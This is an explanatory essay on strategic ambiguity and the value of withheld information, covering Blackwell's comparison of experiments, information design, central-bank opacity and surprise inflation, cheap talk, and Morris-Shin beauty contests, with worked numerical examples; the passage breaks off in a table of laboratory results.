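# Strategic ambiguity and withheld information: when an authority's opacity improves outcomes

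## What withholding information means, and why it can ever help

Strategic ambiguity means withholding or blurring information to influence what other people expect and do. A central bank may decline to say how much unemployment it would accept to bring inflation down. A bank supervisor may keep its examination findings confidential. The United States has for decades avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, hoping to discourage both a Chinese invasion and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. An AI company may test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, then publish the result in full, in outline or not at all.

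An *authority* here is whoever holds information that others would act on and decides whether to release it. *Private information* is what one party knows and the others do not, and *opacity* is any deliberate lack of disclosure. Opacity counts as strategic ambiguity only when the authority chooses it for its effect on other people's expectations and behaviour, rather than to save effort or cover up a mistake. (Decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, for a gamble whose probabilities nobody knows.) A natural first reaction is to think that such conduct can only benefit the authority, and a theorem supports this for a person who decides alone.

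### One person and a forecast

A traveller must choose between a mountain pass and a valley road. The pass is worth 10 to her in clear weather and −10 in a storm. The road is worth 2 in any weather. Storms come on three days in ten. With no forecast she takes the pass, because it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.

Suppose she now gets a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, in both clear weather and storms. After a forecast of clear weather, the chance of a storm falls to about 10 per cent, and she takes the pass. After a storm warning, it rises to 63 per cent, and she takes the road. Her average over all days is 5.76. A perfect forecast would raise it to 7.6. A forecast that is right only 60 per cent of the time leaves it at 4, because a storm warning then raises the chance of a storm to only 39 per cent. The pass is still slightly better than the road (2.17 against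 2), so she takes it, as she would have without a forecast.

The average never drops below 4, because she can always ignore the forecast. This is a claim about *ex ante welfare*, how well off people expect to be before they know the facts. On a particular day, the forecast may well leave her worse off. A false storm warning, for example, sends her down the road, worth 2, when the pass would have been worth 10.

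The statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) made the comparison general. It treated any source of information as an experiment whose outcomes have different probabilities in different states of the world. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if a decision-maker can attain every set of expected losses with A that she can attain with B, whatever actions are open to her. Checking this directly would require going through every possible decision, so Blackwell also studied a test that depends only on the experiments: whether someone with the result of A could produce the equivalent of B by adding random noise. He proved that A is more informative if it passes this test, and proved the converse for two possible states. By 1953, others had proved the general equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*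 (1953) gave a new proof and removed that restriction. In the traveller's case, reversing one in three of the 80 per cent forecasts at random produces a forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time, so no traveller has reason to prefer the 60 per cent forecast, whatever her journey.

The usual measure of a numerical report's accuracy is its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its error. A temperature forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees has a precision of ¼. Halving that standard deviation raises the precision to 1.

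The narrower point that free evidence is worth having has a longer history among philosophers. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, though Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) points to a 1931 article as another forerunner.

These results hold only if the forecast is free, looking at it does not change the weather, and the traveller responds to it sensibly. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better data can do harm when the person acting on them follows a rule that is not the best one for her beliefs. For example, a traveller who takes the road at every storm warning, however unreliable the source, averages 3.92 with the 60 per cent forecast, less than she gets with no forecast. Authorities sometimes defend silence on this ground, saying that the public would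 panic or misread the figures. This defence is coherent, but it depends on the authority's judgement of other people's competence, and it is convenient for the authority to judge them incompetent.

### When other people react

The more important condition is that the weather does not react to the traveller reading a forecast. Competitors, customers and enemies change their behaviour when they know what someone has learned.

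*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If each firm picks its output without seeing the other's choice, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm moves first and the other watches. The leader makes 6 units because it knows its rival will see this and cut back. The follower's best reply is 3 units, so the price falls to 3 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than when it couldn't see the leader's choice. The follower would do better if the leader expected it to ignore what it saw and still make 4 units. But it can't credibly promise this, because once the leader has made 6, making 4 would earn the follower only 8. The follower therefore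 lacks the protection the traveller had, the freedom to ignore information. The leader earns 18 instead of 16, and buyers get more of the product at a lower price.

In that example the harm comes through a rival's actions, but information can also do harm by preventing trade. People who face a common risk can insure one another only until somebody announces who will bear the loss. Hirshleifer (1971) concluded in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

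Information can also change what people believe about one another. A *public signal* is information that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. Someone who hears a public weather warning learns about the weather and about what her neighbours now expect. If people care a great deal about acting alike, a more precise public signal can leave them worse off, according to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

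Having several people involved does not mean that information usually hurts. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) proves that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, extra information cannot hurt the player who gets it, so a player can never gain by informing the opponent. Most of what authorities do lies between pure conflict and the lone traveller, and there extra information can help or hurt. Bertschinger and colleagues give conditions under which a change that leaves every player with less information raises every player's expected payoff. Opacity can therefore help, but whether it does in a given case depends on who reacts and how.

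### Forms of opacity, and what they hide

The simplest way to withhold information is silence, as when a supervisor examines a bank and publishes nothing. A coarse report gives a true category instead of the detail, as when an AI developer says that a model is "above the threshold" but omits the score. An authority can also add random noise to a figure before releasing it. A statistical office may shift the small counts in a table this way so that nobody can identify a single household. A randomised rule leaves the decision itself to chance. A tax office may announce that it audits two in every hundred returns and then draw them by lot, so an insider has nothing to leak until the draw has taken place.

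None of the four forms of opacity is lying. A lie is a message that is false as the audience understands it, and it stops working when the audience finds out. Opacity can still work when the audience fully understands the policy: taxpayers may know all about the lottery and still not know whether it will pick them. Adding noise to a figure is honest if the office has said that it does this and roughly how much it adds, but deceptive if the office presents the figure as exact. Selecting favourable facts is also close to deception, since each sentence may be true while the whole relies on the reader not knowing how the authority made the selection. The distinction between opacity and lying matters for theory as well as morals, because the standard models assume an audience that understands the policy and draws the right conclusions from it, including from silence. People who expect good news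 to be disclosed may read silence as bad news, and enough of that reasoning can force nearly everything into the open, a process called unravelling.

The form of opacity tells one less about its effects than the kind of fact behind it, because different facts concern different people.

| What the authority hides | Example | Who reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Its goals | A central bank does not say how much unemployment it would accept for lower inflation | Workers and firms agreeing wages and prices |
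| The state of the world | A supervisor does not publish what it found in a bank's books | Depositors and investors |
| The rule it follows | A tax office does not say what triggers an audit | Taxpayers |
| Its strength | A government neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons | Rival governments |

Hidden goals, for instance, matter to economists mainly because they may allow surprise inflation, a rise in prices that workers did not foresee when they agreed to their wages. The rows can overlap. For example, an AI model's test result is information about the state of the world for the model's users, and also a measure of strength for a competing developer or a foreign government.

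### Three questions for any argument

Anyone who claims that opacity improves outcomes should be able to say whose welfare improves, whether the authority can commit to its policy, and whether the audience can learn the fact another way. An example in *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), adapted from earlier work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows how much the answers matter.

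A firm is considering an investment that gains it 0.55 if the economy is in a good state and loses it 1 if the state is bad. The two states are equally likely, so without further information the firm stays out, since investing would lose it 0.225 on average. A government wants the firm to invest in either state and controls what the firm learns. If it discloses the state, the firm invests half the time and gains 0.275 on average. The government can get more investment by sometimes recommending it in the bad state too. It recommends investing always in the good state and 55 per cent of the time in the bad one, and otherwise advises against it. When the firm hears "invest", its expected gain from investing is exactly zero, so it has no reason to refuse. (A slightly lower percentage would give it a positive reason to accept.) The firm now invests 77.5 per cent of the time.

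The government gets what it wanted by being opaque, but the firm's expected gain falls from 0.275 to zero. One could still defend the policy if the investment benefits workers or neighbouring businesses, but one would have to identify who benefits and count the firm's loss. Measuring only what a secret is worth to the person who holds it is not enough. In Hirshleifer's model of identical corn owners, one owner who secretly learns which of two harvests is coming can raise his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading on the knowledge. If all the owners learn it together, prices adjust, nobody gains from trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

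The government's scheme also depends on *commitment*, the ability to fix a disclosure policy in advance and keep to it once the facts are known. If the state is bad and the policy calls for advising against investment, a government that cares only about investment would rather say "invest" anyway. A firm that expects this learns nothing from the recommendation and stays out, so investment drops from 77.5 per cent to zero. Bergemann and Morris treat commitment as a useful benchmark but concede that it may be a problematic assumption in many settings. A real authority needs something to keep it to its policy, such as a law, a published procedure, an outside auditor, or a reputation worth more than the gain from one broken promise.

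Finally, the firm may have its own private signal of the state, which is correct with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.6, the government has as much influence as before, because even a favourable signal would be too weak to persuade the firm to invest. At *q* = 0.9, the government can get the firm to invest at most roughly 58 per cent of the time, and only if it can tailor its advice to what the firm has already heard. At *q* = 1, the firm invests only in the good state, whatever the government says. Secrecy therefore achieves little when the relevant audience can easily discover the fact being withheld, though it may still keep that fact from people with fewer resources.

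### The vocabulary of AI testing

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as break into a protected computer network or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, and some governments have institutes that run them too. Developers also set *capability thresholds* in advance, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, such as tighter limits on who may use the model. The developer reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model in a document called a *system card*. There, the developer can give scores and methods in full, leave out a test, or state only that the model is below the threshold. From that last statement, outsiders can tell which safeguards to expect but not how close the model came to the threshold.

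## Hiding goals: central banks and surprise inflation

Unions and employers agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise, so they build in the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour is cheaper than firms had planned for, so they hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. A central bank that wants more employment therefore has a reason to create more inflation than people expect, but people who know this will expect more inflation from the start.

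### Why a well-meaning bank inflates too much

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can fall into this trap. In one of their examples, society would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. A government could keep people away by refusing ever to build levees. But once the houses are there, building levees is the best choice, and since everyone can foresee this, people build the houses. The plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. In their inflation example, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation exceeds what people expected. A policymaker who makes the best choice at every moment ends up with high inflation and the usual unemployment, because people come to expect the inflation.

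Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a formula. The authority's loss in each period is

a·π²/2 − b(π − πe)

where π is inflation and πe is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of a surprise, and b measures how much the authority values it. Once people have formed their expectations, one more unit of inflation costs aπ and brings in b, so the authority stops at π = b/a, whatever πe happens to be.

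With a = 1 and b = 2, if people expect no inflation and the authority delivers 2, its loss is 2 − 4 = −2, which is better than the loss of 0 from delivering none. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect 2. The authority delivers 2, nobody is surprised, and the loss is 2. A binding promise of zero inflation would have reduced the loss to 0.

The authority in this model has the same preferences as a representative citizen. Surprise inflation helps because taxes and unemployment benefits leave people working less than would be good for everyone, or because it shrinks the government's debt without a new tax. Barro and Gordon estimated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of US public debt by about $10 billion.

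Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. Suppose the public stops trusting an authority for one period after it breaks its word. The lowest inflation the authority can credibly promise is then (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight it gives today to a loss one period ahead. With b/a = 2, a patient authority (q = 0.9) can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.1, while an impatient one (q = 0.5) can promise no lower than 0.67.

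### What hiding the goal is worth

So far everyone knows b. Suppose instead that b is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that the authority learns which before people agree their wages. It chooses π = b/a whether or not it discloses b, so inflation is 1 or 3 either way. Disclosure changes only expectations. People expect the actual inflation rate if they know b, and the average, 2, if they don't.

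| Authority's loss (a = 1) | b = 1 | b = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know b | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Authority hides b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Hiding b produces an average gain of 1. Inflation runs one unit above expectations when b = 3, for a gain of 3, and one unit below when b = 1, for a loss of 1. The harm from inflation is the same as when b is public, but inflation now exceeds expectations when a surprise is most valuable. In general, the gain is Var(b)/a, the variance of b divided by a. It doesn't require people to be wrong on average, since they expect inflation of 2 and it averages 2.

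Hiding the goal reduces the loss, but by less than commitment would. Committing to zero inflation every year would give a loss of 0, compared with 1.5 when the goal is hidden and there is no commitment. Barro and Gordon also derived the best rule for an authority that can bind itself, π = (b − b̄)/a, where b̄ is the average of b. In this example, the rule sets inflation at 1 when b = 3 and −1 when b = 1, for an average loss of −0.5. The authority accepts a seemingly needless recession in quiet times because this keeps expected inflation at zero for the times when stimulus matters. This rule also works only if the public does not know b when it signs its contracts. If the public knew b, the authority could do no better than zero inflation and a loss of 0. Hiding b therefore lowers the average loss by 1 without commitment and by 0.5 with it. Basar and Salmon (1987), in *Credibility and the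 value of information transmission*, derived formulas for a one-period model that give the same average losses with b hidden, 1.5 without commitment and −0.5 with it.

Barro and Gordon noted, however, that secrecy gives the authority no advantage if b changes only after people have signed their contracts, because people can't act on the news even if they hear it at once.

### When the gain belongs to the public

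The figures above are the authority's losses. They are also the public's losses only if b tracks what the public needs, for example by rising when an oil shock threatens jobs. But b might instead rise because an election is near. We can separate the two cases by giving the public its own value of stimulus and keeping everything else the same.

| Public's own value of stimulus | Public's average loss, b known | Public's average loss, b hidden |
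|---|---|---|
| Same as the authority's b | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Always 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 when b = 1, and 1 when b = 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The authority gains 1 from secrecy in every row. The public's gain is the covariance between its own value of stimulus and the authority's, divided by a, which is 1, 0 and −1 in the three rows. The public gains nothing on average if the authority's stimulus is random from its point of view, and it is harmed if the authority stimulates in booms because booms and elections coincide. Even in the middle row, the formula overstates the public's gain because it leaves out the harm from uncertainty, such as the loss to a union that agrees to a wage that turns out too high or too low.

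The best-known theory of central-bank vagueness starts with a policymaker who has his own objective, which Cukierman and Meltzer (1986) described as politically motivated in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*. The weight he puts on stimulus drifts over time, and only he knows what it is. He also controls the money supply imperfectly, so actual money growth is what he planned plus a random error. The public sees only the total, so when money grows faster than usual, people can't tell whether it reflects a lasting change in his priorities or a temporary error. They therefore learn his priorities slowly from past money growth.

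A small extension of the example shows why the error helps him. Let b stay at 1 or 3 for several years, and let money growth, which here equals inflation, miss the plan by one unit up or down at even odds. In the first year the public knows nothing, and the gain is 1 with or without errors. If control is exact, that year's growth gives b away and there are no further gains. If it is noisy, growth of 2 could mean b = 1 with an upward error or b = 3 with a downward one, and this happens half the time. The public therefore stays in the dark with a probability of one half in the second year and a quarter in the third, and the gains are 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Over many years they add up to nearly 2 instead of 1. (This leaves out discounting, and any attempt by the policymaker to disguise his plans.)

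Cukierman and Meltzer measured credibility by how quickly the public recognises a change in the policymaker's goals. Credibility is lower when control of money is noisier. Less obviously, it is also lower when goals are more stable, because people who have rarely seen them change attribute an unusual year to error. The main result is that a policymaker who can choose how accurately to control money does not always choose the most accurate method. He is more likely to prefer a less accurate one if his priorities are hard to predict or if he cares little about the future. Cukierman and Meltzer offered this as an explanation of the Federal Reserve's preference for ambiguity.

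The theory explains a policymaker's behaviour but does not defend it. It does not tie his shifting priorities to the public's needs, and looser control also leads him to produce higher and more variable money growth. The way the model counts losses is another reason for doubt. In Basar and Salmon's restatement, the policymaker's loss depends on the money growth he planned, without the errors, although the public lives with the growth that occurs. If the errors in the example counted at the same rate as other inflation, they would add 0.5 to his loss every year, and exact control would be the better choice even for him.

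Hidden intentions can also hurt an authority that would benefit from revealing them. In Barro (1986), *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, a central bank may or may not have committed to zero inflation, and the public can't tell which. The uncommitted bank imitates the committed one for a while, then begins to gamble on a burst of inflation. During that phase, people expect inflation of (b/a)(1 − r)/2, where r is the interest rate. With b/a = 2, a = 1 and r = 0.05, they expect 0.95. The committed bank still delivers zero, so it causes a small recession every period, with a loss of 1.9, compared with 2 under no commitment. If it could prove its commitment, the loss would be zero.

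### Why vague statements can be the most informative

Such a bank would like to announce its intentions, but anyone can make the same announcement. In the earlier example, the authority's b is either 1 or 3. If b = 1 and people believe that it is, the authority's loss is 0.5 instead of 1.5, so it would like to tell them. If b = 3 but people think it is 1, inflation is 3 when they expected 1, and the authority's loss is −1.5 instead of 1.5. The authority would therefore claim that b = 1 in either case, and sensible people would ignore the claim.

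Economists call a message that requires no sacrifice to send and that nobody can check *cheap talk*. It conveys nothing here because every authority, whatever its goals, wants people to expect as little inflation as possible. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests differ only moderately, so that senders with different information want to create different beliefs. *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein 1989) applied their result to the Federal Reserve. Because the Fed wants to steer expectations, it cannot reveal its objectives both precisely and credibly, but it can credibly say that they lie within a range.

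In *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, Haubrich (1995) gives the example of a bank regulator with a preferred level of risk for banks. Only the regulator knows this level, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The bank's preferred level is higher by 1/24. If the regulator announces its exact preference, say 0.50, and the bank believes it, the bank chooses 0.54. The regulator would therefore do better to announce 0.46, so that the bank chooses 0.50. But the bank anticipates this and adds more, so the regulator understates further, and soon the bank can learn nothing from the announcement.

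Now suppose the regulator can say only "low" (0 to 1/2), "medium" (1/2 to 5/6) or "high" (5/6 to 1). The bank takes the middle of the range and adds 1/24, so its risk level is about 0.29, 0.71 or 0.96. A regulator that prefers 0.60 would like slightly less risk than 0.71, but it can get less only by saying "low", and 0.29 is much further from 0.60, so it truthfully says "medium". A regulator that prefers exactly 1/2 is equally far from 0.29 and 0.71, which is why the boundary between "low" and "medium" is at 1/2.

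Three words give the bank a good deal of information, cutting the variance of the preferred level, as the bank sees it, by five sixths, from 1/12 to 1/72. Three is the most that works in this example because a fourth range would have zero width. If the bank wanted 1/12 more risk than the regulator, only two ranges would be possible, and at 1/4 or above, no division into ranges would work.

Both sides want the regulator to convey as much as it can, and ranges are the most it can convey, so the vagueness is not meant to surprise anyone. The regulator's average loss, measured as the squared distance between the risk it wants and the risk it gets, is about 0.085 if it says nothing and 0.016 with the three ranges. A binding commitment to report its exact preference truthfully would reduce the loss to 0.002 and make the bank better off too.

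John Conlon objected to Stein's argument in 1994, and Haubrich explains the objection with the same numbers. A regulator that prefers 2/3 might announce "between 5/12 and 5/6" instead of one of the expected ranges. If the bank believes this, it chooses exactly 2/3. The regulator has got what it wanted with a small lie, but once banks learn to allow for small lies, the ranges lose their meaning. The ranges keep their meaning only if people react to an unfamiliar announcement by abruptly changing their expectations or by ignoring it. Such reactions are more plausible for a fixed scale that everybody knows, such as official ratings, than for the wording of a speech. Stein's argument is also weaker when there are many banks with different appetites for risk, because their average response is smoother than any single bank's.

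### Being clear while seeming vague

These theories assume that people know how reliable the authority's statements are. *The Mystique of Central Bank Speak* (Geraats, 2005) drops that assumption. In its model, the central bank has targets for inflation and output, both of which can shift, and the public gets a noisy signal of each. The model distinguishes how accurate a signal is from how accurate people think it is.

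If people correctly judge how accurate the bank's information is, the bank does best to be fully open about its inflation target and silent about its output target. Openness about the inflation target brings expectations into line with it, so the bank has less need to reduce output to reach it. But people who learn that the bank wants more output expect more inflation, which makes inflation harder to hold steady. If people can misjudge the accuracy, Geraats advises the bank to give accurate information about its output target but let people think it unreliable. Accuracy keeps errors in the information from disturbing expectations, and people don't react strongly to information they think is unreliable.

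Suppose the bank in her formula weighs inflation and output equally, and its loss from a shifting output target is set at 1 when people see the target perfectly and know that they do. The loss falls to 0.63 when signals have half the maximum accuracy and people know this, and to 0.56 when signals are perfect but people think them half as accurate. It falls to 0.25 when people ignore the signals, however accurate they are. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the appearance of opacity, and actual openness helps only when people partly rely on the signals.

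This works only while the public misjudges how much the bank is telling it, so the practice is close to deception. In an extension, Geraats assumed that the bank's targets shift for its own reasons while society's stay fixed. When people judge accuracy correctly, society is then better off with full openness if the square of the bank's weight on inflation exceeds society's weight, and with full opacity if it is lower. If society's weight is 0.5, a bank with a weight of 0.8 should be open (0.64 is more than 0.5) and one with a weight of 0.6 should be opaque (0.36 is less).

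*Imperfect Transparency and the Strategic Use of Information* (Hughes Hallett and Viegi, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of central bank transparency. A bank has *political transparency* if the public knows how much weight it gives to output against inflation. It has *economic transparency* if the public knows its target values and the information behind its decisions. In the paper's model, a bank can gain by hiding its priorities, because it can then appear tougher on inflation than it is and have lower inflation on average. The gain disappears if secrecy creates too much uncertainty, and the public would be better off knowing the bank's priorities. Hiding targets and data usually gives the bank no strategic advantage.

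That last result seems to contradict Geraats, who found that silence about the output target helps, but the two studies measure opacity differently. Hughes Hallett and Viegi measure it by how far the bank's true target is from the public's estimate, so a fully transparent bank's target always matches that estimate. Geraats holds the target's variability fixed and changes how well the public can observe it, so only her comparison isolates the effect of disclosure.

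If a central bank publishes its inflation forecast and the public knows its targets, anyone can infer its priorities. A bank that wants to keep its priorities hidden therefore cannot publish its forecasts.

### The evidence, and what central banks now do

*Three Models of Imperfect Transparency in Monetary Policy* tested such predictions across central banks, using a transparency index built by Eijffinger and Geraats. It found that average inflation and output differed little between more and less transparent banks. Inflation was steadier where banks were more transparent, but output was less steady.

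The finding on averages fits the simple example, in which inflation averages 2 whether or not the authority hides its goal. It gives less support to Cukierman and Meltzer, in whose model looser monetary control leads to more money growth. The finding on variability is the opposite of Geraats's result that openness makes inflation less steady and output steadier when the public judges accuracy correctly. These results establish a direction at most and provide little evidence about cause, since a country with steady inflation may find openness easier. An overall index could also hide opposite effects if openness about the inflation target helps and openness about the output target harms.

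Central banks have become much more open. In 1987 Alan Greenspan, then the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, said he had learned to "mumble with great incoherence". Until 1994 the Fed did not announce its interest-rate target after its meetings. Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, made openness a priority, which *What Kind of Transparency?* presents as part of a worldwide shift. By 2003, as Hughes Hallett and Viegi recorded, central banks were issuing inflation forecasts and long explanations of their decisions, and some published votes. The European Central Bank was the main exception. In 2000 Goldman Sachs asked its clients to rate how well they understood their own central bank's decisions, on a scale of 1 to 5. The Fed scored 4.3 and the European Central Bank 2.2.

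Central banks have become most open about their inflation goal, where theory most clearly recommends openness. Many have a numerical target, though Geraats observed that central bankers remained notorious for mumbling. Some of the remaining vagueness may have little to do with hidden goals. In *Reputation for Confidence*, Gati and Handlan (2025) modelled a central bank that is unsure of its own forecasts and must also consider how sure the public thinks it is. The mismatch between its confidence and the public's perception leads it to be deliberately imprecise, and to speak more precisely when it is more confident. They compared the model with internal Fed documents and newspaper reports. The Fed's language largely matched the model, but the Fed responded less to its reputation than predicted. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements*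 (2026) reports that, in Fed announcements from 1994 to 2025, Treasury markets moved more on news about interest rates when the Fed's guidance was more precise.

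## Public announcements that crowd out private knowledge

An authority with no goals to hide can still do harm by publishing an inaccurate figure. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly balance of trade reports because errors in the monthly figures seemed to be making financial markets too volatile. Morris and Shin (2002) give this example in *Social Value of Public Information* and explain that sensible people may give substantial weight to a figure they know is unreliable, because each knows that everyone else has seen it and will react to it.

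### Leaning on what everyone has heard

In Morris and Shin's model, many people each choose a number. They could be investors valuing the same company. An investor wants her number to be close to the true value, θ, but also close to other investors' numbers, since she may have to sell to them. Economists call this a *beauty contest* because John Maynard Keynes compared financial markets to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

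A person who chooses the number a gets a payoff of

−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄)

L is the average squared distance between her number and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L over the population. The weight r, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about matching others. Subtracting L̄ makes the matching part zero-sum across the population, so society loses only when people's numbers are far from the truth.

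Everyone sees a public signal y with precision α. Each person also has a private signal x with precision β, and the errors are independent. Her best estimate of θ is the average of the two signals, weighted by precision: (αy + βx)/(α + β). Her best choice is (1 − r) times this estimate plus r times her estimate of the average choice.

To find the equilibrium, suppose everyone gives weight k to the private signal and 1 − k to the public one. Private errors cancel out in a large population, so the average choice is kθ + (1 − k)y. The best reply to this gives the private signal a weight of (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β). In equilibrium that weight must equal k, so

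k = β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)]

People therefore treat their private signals as if the precision were β(1 − r) instead of β. The expected loss is k²/β from private errors plus (1 − k)²/α from the public error, which comes to

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

A numerical example shows why people give the public signal so much weight. Suppose both signals have a precision of 1, the public signal is 0 and one person's private signal is 8. Her estimate of θ is 4. She expects other people's private signals to average 4 too, so she expects their estimates of θ to average 2. By the same reasoning, she expects their guesses about the average estimate to average 1. The expected average moves closer to 0 with each further round of guesses about guesses, because the public signal is the only thing she knows the others have seen. If r = 0.75, she chooses 1.6 rather than her estimate of 4.

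### When a poor announcement is worse than silence

The table gives the results for r = 0.75 and β = 1. The best weight is the one that would minimise expected loss if everybody used it.

| Precision of public signal (α) | Weight people give it | Best weight | Expected loss | Loss with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
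| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

An announcement with a precision of 0.125 raises the loss by a third compared with silence. People would benefit from it if they gave it a weight of 0.11, but they give it three times that weight, and its error alone then contributes 0.89 to the loss. At a precision of 0.5 the announcement is no better or worse than silence, and at 1 it is clearly better.

Unlike the lone traveller, an investor in a beauty contest can't protect herself by ignoring a poor signal, because she loses if others follow it and she doesn't.

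The case for silence is stronger when people know more themselves. If the precision of private information, β, were 2 instead of 1, an announcement would need a precision of 1 instead of 0.5 to do as well as silence. Morris and Shin added that people who expect to rely on the announcement will gather less private information if it is costly to gather.

### How poor it has to be

Many readers, including *The Economist*, took the result as a warning against central-bank openness. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, kept the model and asked when the warning applies. A little more precision raises the loss only if

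α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above ½, so the condition can hold only if people care more about matching each other than about the truth. Its maximum is 1/8, at r = 0.75. Even then, the condition holds only if the variance of the public signal's error is more than eight times that of a private signal's error. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, it must be more than 10⅔ times as large.

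Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any single investor. He cited research by Christina and David Romer, who found in 2000 that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

An announcement can be worse than silence even when making it more precise would help, as when α lies between 0.125 and 0.5 in the table. It is better than silence only if its precision exceeds β(2r − 1), which is always true when it is as precise as people's private signals. Svensson also pointed out that complete silence is hypothetical, because some public information always exists.

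Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in their reply under the same title, accepted his conclusions but noted that the requirement becomes demanding as r approaches 1. At r = 0.95, an announcement must be at least 90 per cent as precise as private information. They then considered cases in which the authority and the public share a mistake.

In one example, two people with r = 0.5 have private signals that contain the same misconception. The central bank has one source that contains it and another, equally accurate, that does not. If the bank combines the sources, its announcement is twice as precise as one based on the independent source alone. Yet the expected loss is higher with the combined announcement (0.39) than with the less precise one (0.35), because the combined announcement reinforces the misconception.

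This is an argument for leaving out a source rather than staying silent, which would bring a loss of 0.50. The argument also depends on how much of the misconception reaches the bank. Svensson thought that a bank averaging many people's private information would pick up half as much of it. In that case, the loss from the combined announcement falls to 0.20, and combining the sources is the better policy.

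Morris and colleagues also had a worry that does not depend on these numbers. A central bank watches markets to learn about the economy, but the more its own statements move the markets, the less it can learn from watching them.

### When acting alike is worth something

So far, we have assumed that society gains nothing when people match one another. Angeletos and Pavan (2005) dropped this assumption in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*. They compared how strongly people coordinate with how strongly they would coordinate if each considered the effects on everyone else.

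In one version of the model, firms' return on investment rises with total investment, and each firm gives a weight of 0.25 to what it expects other firms to invest. The best weight for the group is 0.5, but firms choose a lower one because each ignores the benefit its investment brings to others. If the public and private signals are equally precise, firms give the public signal a weight of 0.57 when 0.67 would be better. Because they rely too little on public information, a more precise announcement always helps.

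Angeletos and Pavan distinguished the accuracy of people's information from how far they share the same errors. Changing only the second gives different results in different settings:

| Setting | How much people coordinate | Effect of more shared errors, at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | Too much | Can help or hurt |
| Investment that raises other firms' returns | Too little | Helps |
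| Firms setting prices for similar but distinct products | Too little | Helps |
| Producers in a competitive market | The right amount | Hurts |

In the competitive market, each producer prefers to make less when others make more. Shared errors lead them to overproduce or underproduce together, so it is better for their errors to differ, though more accurate information still helps.

Even accurate information can do harm if people respond to it in ways that benefit themselves but not society. Suppose firms invest to earn a return that comes entirely at other firms' expense. Better information about that return leads them to adjust their investment to it more closely, which lowers welfare even though no firm is trying to match what the others do.

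Svensson's objection also depends on how much harm shared errors do. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, assumed that society cares λ times as much about the average choice missing the truth as about people's choices differing from one another. Morris and Shin's model is the case λ = 1. Silence is better than an announcement if α/β is below λ − 2(1 − r). With r = 0.75 and λ = 2, that limit is 1.5, so silence is better even when the announcement is somewhat more precise than private information. With λ = 0.5, the limit is zero and silence is never better. Comparing forecasting records therefore can't show whether silence is better without an estimate of the harm from shared errors.

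### How people weigh public signals in the laboratory

Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested the predicted weights in an experiment published in 2014. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) describes the experiment's design and derives the results' implications for welfare. The subjects played in pairs. For each pair, the experimenters drew a number between 50 and 450. Both players saw the same public signal of the number, and each also saw a private signal that was as precise as the public one.

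Subjects first played five rounds in which only closeness to the hidden number counted (r = 0), then ten in which only closeness to their partner's choice counted (r = 1), and then thirty with r between 0 and 1. At r = 0.75, for example, a player received 400 points minus the squared distance between her choice and the hidden number, and minus three times the squared distance between her choice and her partner's. About a hundred people played that version, so each person makes up 1.0 per cent of the published breakdown.

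| r | Predicted weight on public signal | Weight with two steps of reasoning | Average observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
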